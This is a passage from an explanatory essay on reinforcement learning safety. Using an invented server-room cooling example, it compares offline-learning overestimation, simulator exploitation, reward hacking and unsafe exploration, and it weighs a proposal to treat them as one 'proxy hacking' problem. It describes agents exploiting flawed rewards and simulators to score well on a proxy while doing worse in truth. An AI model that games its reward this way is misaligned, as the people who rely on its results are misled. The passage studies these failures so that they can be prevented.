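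This caution can keep an agent from finding better actions. If the old server-room controller had only ever used high cooling, a cautious agent would stay with high and never discover that medium saves 20 units an hour. *RankQ* (2026) warns that a popular method of penalising unrecorded actions can push their estimated values far too low. Developers can let the agent continue learning on the real system, but this brings back the danger of real trials, and *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (2026) notes that performance usually drops catastrophically at first.

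Offline learning can still work well. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, achieved the 14–21% savings mentioned earlier over 2,000 hours in a commercial data centre, with no safety violations. They had ruled out training on the live system as too dangerous and simulators as too inaccurate. Their records covered few actions, so they built physical knowledge into the model to help it predict the effects of other actions. The operator first let the policy control four of a room's 11 cooling units, then six, then all 11.

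They also compared methods on a smaller test system with 22 servers. One standard offline method, which deliberately lowers its estimates for unrecorded actions, saved energy but often failed to keep temperatures within the limit, so caution about unfamiliar actions does not guarantee safety. The violation counts relied on temperature sensors and could have missed a hot spot between them, as in the invented server room.

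### The case for a single cause

Dann and colleagues treat simulator exploitation, reward hacking and offline overestimation as one problem, which they call proxy hacking. In each case, an agent maximises an imperfect estimate of a policy's value, and training finds policies whose estimated value is too high. A policy's return is the reward in each state weighted by how often the policy visits that state (its occupancy), so a bad policy can look good because the reward function is wrong or because the simulator gives the wrong occupancy. Dann and colleagues prove that the sum of these errors over the states a policy visits limits how far its estimated value can be from its true value.

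*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends Skalse and colleagues' impossibility theorem from rewards to simulators. If the set of policies allows small changes in every direction, a flawed simulator ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, with the same exceptions as for a flawed reward.

The paper also proves that a flawed reward can reproduce any single ranking reversal that a flawed simulator causes. In the server room example, the simulator wrongly ranks low cooling above medium. A reward of 1 for low and −1 for medium produces the same wrong ranking without a simulator.

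The shared remedies are perhaps better evidence for the unified view. Keeping a policy close to known behaviour limits reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' method and overestimation in offline learning. Amigo and colleagues used the same procedure for errors in their simulator and in their learned reward. They trained policies to exploit the errors, ran those policies on the robot and corrected what had gone wrong.

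### Where the unified view breaks down

Dann and colleagues go further and call simulator exploitation and reward hacking "formally isomorphic", meaning that they have the same mathematical structure. This is too strong, because simulator exploitation can be described as reward hacking, but some reward hacking can't be described as simulator exploitation. Suppose an agent earns a point whenever it presses button A. A proxy that rewards button B instead is hackable, because switching from A to B raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. No simulator error could have this effect, because the true reward depends only on which button the agent presses, not on what the button does.

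Errors in a simulator also matter more when the agent plans further ahead. If the discount factor γ is 0, the agent counts only its immediate reward, so wrong transition probabilities have no effect, while a wrong reward can still mislead it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates how far ahead an agent can safely plan. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the limit on 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps the agent takes into account, is

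$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

Here δ is the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong outcomes at any step. Within this limit, one policy never scores more than ε points higher than another in the simulator when the other is really better by more than ε. If δ is 0.005 and ε is 1, the limit is about 15 steps. Planning less far ahead can therefore protect an agent from a poor simulator, but it means ignoring later consequences and wouldn't help with a reward that is wrong from the first step.

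Unsafe exploration is harder to fit into the unified view, and Dann and colleagues don't include it. An untrained agent that picks cooling settings at random overheats the rack in a third of the hours it runs, even though its reward is correct and it has not yet optimised anything.

A defender of the unified view could reply that the agent's own value estimate is also a proxy. Many agents explore by assuming that unfamiliar actions are good, so they may try low cooling because they overestimate its value. Fujimoto and colleagues similarly suggest that overestimation may be a source of useful exploration. On this view, unsafe exploration happens when an agent acts on an error in its value estimate before correcting it.

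That explains some cases, but an agent can also cause harm when its estimates are right. Suppose low cooling overheats a rack in one server room out of ten, and the agent has estimated this risk correctly but can't tell which rooms are affected. An hour at low cooling costs 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 260 = 80 units on average, the same as medium cooling. Nine times out of ten, the trial also reveals a way to save 20 units an hour from then on. An agent that minimizes only average cost should therefore try low cooling, which will overheat a rack in one room out of ten. A strict enough cost limit would prevent this, but a more accurate estimate of the average wouldn't.

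The simulator's designers and the exploring agent both lacked knowledge of the hot air, but ignorance of how the environment behaves isn't the single cause of all three problems, because it doesn't explain reward hacking. With the misplaced sensor, the agent could run low cooling for a million hours, learn exactly what the sensor's readings would be, and only become more certain of the wrong choice. Moving the sensor would fix that, but an agent that learns by trial would still have to overheat the rack to find out what low cooling does, unless somebody told it first.
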